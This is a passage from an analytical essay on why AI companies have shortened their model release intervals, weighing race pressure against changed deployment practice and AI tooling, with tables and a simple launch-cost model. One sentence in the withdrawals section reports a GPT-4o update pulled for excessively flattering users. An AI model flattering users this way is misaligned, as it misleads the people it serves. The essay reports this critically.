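| Spacing | Regular within a product line | Irregular, depending on rivals | Steadily shorter | Opus releases were fairly regular in 2026 and did not steadily speed up; the sample is small |
| Rivals' surprises | No change of date | Launches move | No change of date | GPT-5.2 reportedly moved after Gemini 3; most other cases unknown |
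| Size of each step | Shrinks with the interval | Shrinks, sometimes to nothing | Stays the same or grows | Anthropic's average step fell from 5.1 to 2.9 points as its interval halved |
| Testing time | Shorter where changes are small | Shorter than testers want | Shorter with the same coverage | OpenAI squeezed some tests in 2024 and reportedly in 2025; the trend across firms is unknown |
| Withdrawn releases | Quick reversals, or fixes in the next version | More launches that firms regret | Unknown | A few cases; the rate is unknown |
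| Behaviour when well ahead | Keeps to its schedule | Waits longer | Keeps speeding up | Mixed, with very few clear leads |

The capability gain per release is the best test of the AI tools explanation. Segreto argues that capability is compounding only if the interval between releases shrinks while the gain per release holds steady. If Anthropic had kept gaining 2.3 points per release when its interval fell from 55 days to 29, it would now gain about 28 points a year. Epoch AI's figure for the frontier has held steady at 14 points a year, with no sign of such a speedup. The gain per release is less useful for separating changed practice from race pressure, because a firm that hurries a launch also has less time to improve the model.

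Surprises are better for separating race pressure from changed deployment practice, but the cases are hard to interpret. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash five days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Anthropic released Opus 5 three days after that. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* recounts that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Rivals were therefore in less immediate danger of losing customers than one would expect from K3's score.

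Withdrawals are similarly ambiguous. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. But it kept GPT-5.2 available after Altman conceded that the company had "screwed that up" when asked about the model's writing quality, according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*. He said OpenAI had focused mostly on reasoning and coding, and promised better writing in later versions. The reported rush to answer Google may have contributed, but a firm that releases every month or two can also leave a flaw for the next version without pressure from a rival. The interruptions to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that Mollick (2026) mentions in *The twilight of the chatbots* don't help settle the question, because the government caused them.

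GPT-4 gave OpenAI the longest clear lead in this period. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI released no model better than GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus had overtaken it. It then released an improved GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and GPT-4o in May. OpenAI seems to have relaxed until a rival caught up, although it was also short of chips in 2023, and the scores are close enough that Epoch AI may have the order wrong. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had a stronger model in restricted use but still released Opus 4.7 and, six weeks later, Opus 4.8. That fits a practice of regular releases, but Anthropic was not clearly ahead among models the public could buy, so it may still have felt pressure to launch.

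### How the causes reinforce each other

A simple model shows how pressure can create a practice that outlasts it. Suppose improvements accumulate evenly and each launch costs c, for testing, documentation and publicity. Each day's worth of improvement costs the firm h for every day it waits for a launch, because customers might go elsewhere. If the firm launches every T days, its average daily cost is

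c/T + hT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/h). Shops can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. Race pressure raises h, while better procedures and AI tools lower c. Either change shortens the interval, so the interval alone can't show which of them happened.

| Stage | Cost per launch (c) | Cost of waiting (h) | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 0.05 | 60 days |
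| Rivals make waiting costlier | 90 | 0.10 | 42 days |
| The firm makes launches cheaper | 45 | 0.10 | 30 days |
| Pressure returns to its old level | 45 | 0.05 | 42 days |

The numbers are invented, but the sequence is plausible. At 42 days, the firm launches often enough that automated tests and a standard rollout procedure are worth setting up. Once it has them, each launch takes little work, so the firm continues to release more often than before even if its rivals slow down. Mozilla likewise adopted its faster schedule partly to compete with Chrome and then kept to it as routine.

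Changed deployment practice can also create race pressure. If AI tools speed up one firm's work enough for it to launch every month, its rivals' customers may come to expect the same. The rivals would then have to launch more often to keep up, perhaps with smaller improvements, whether or not they have equally good tools.
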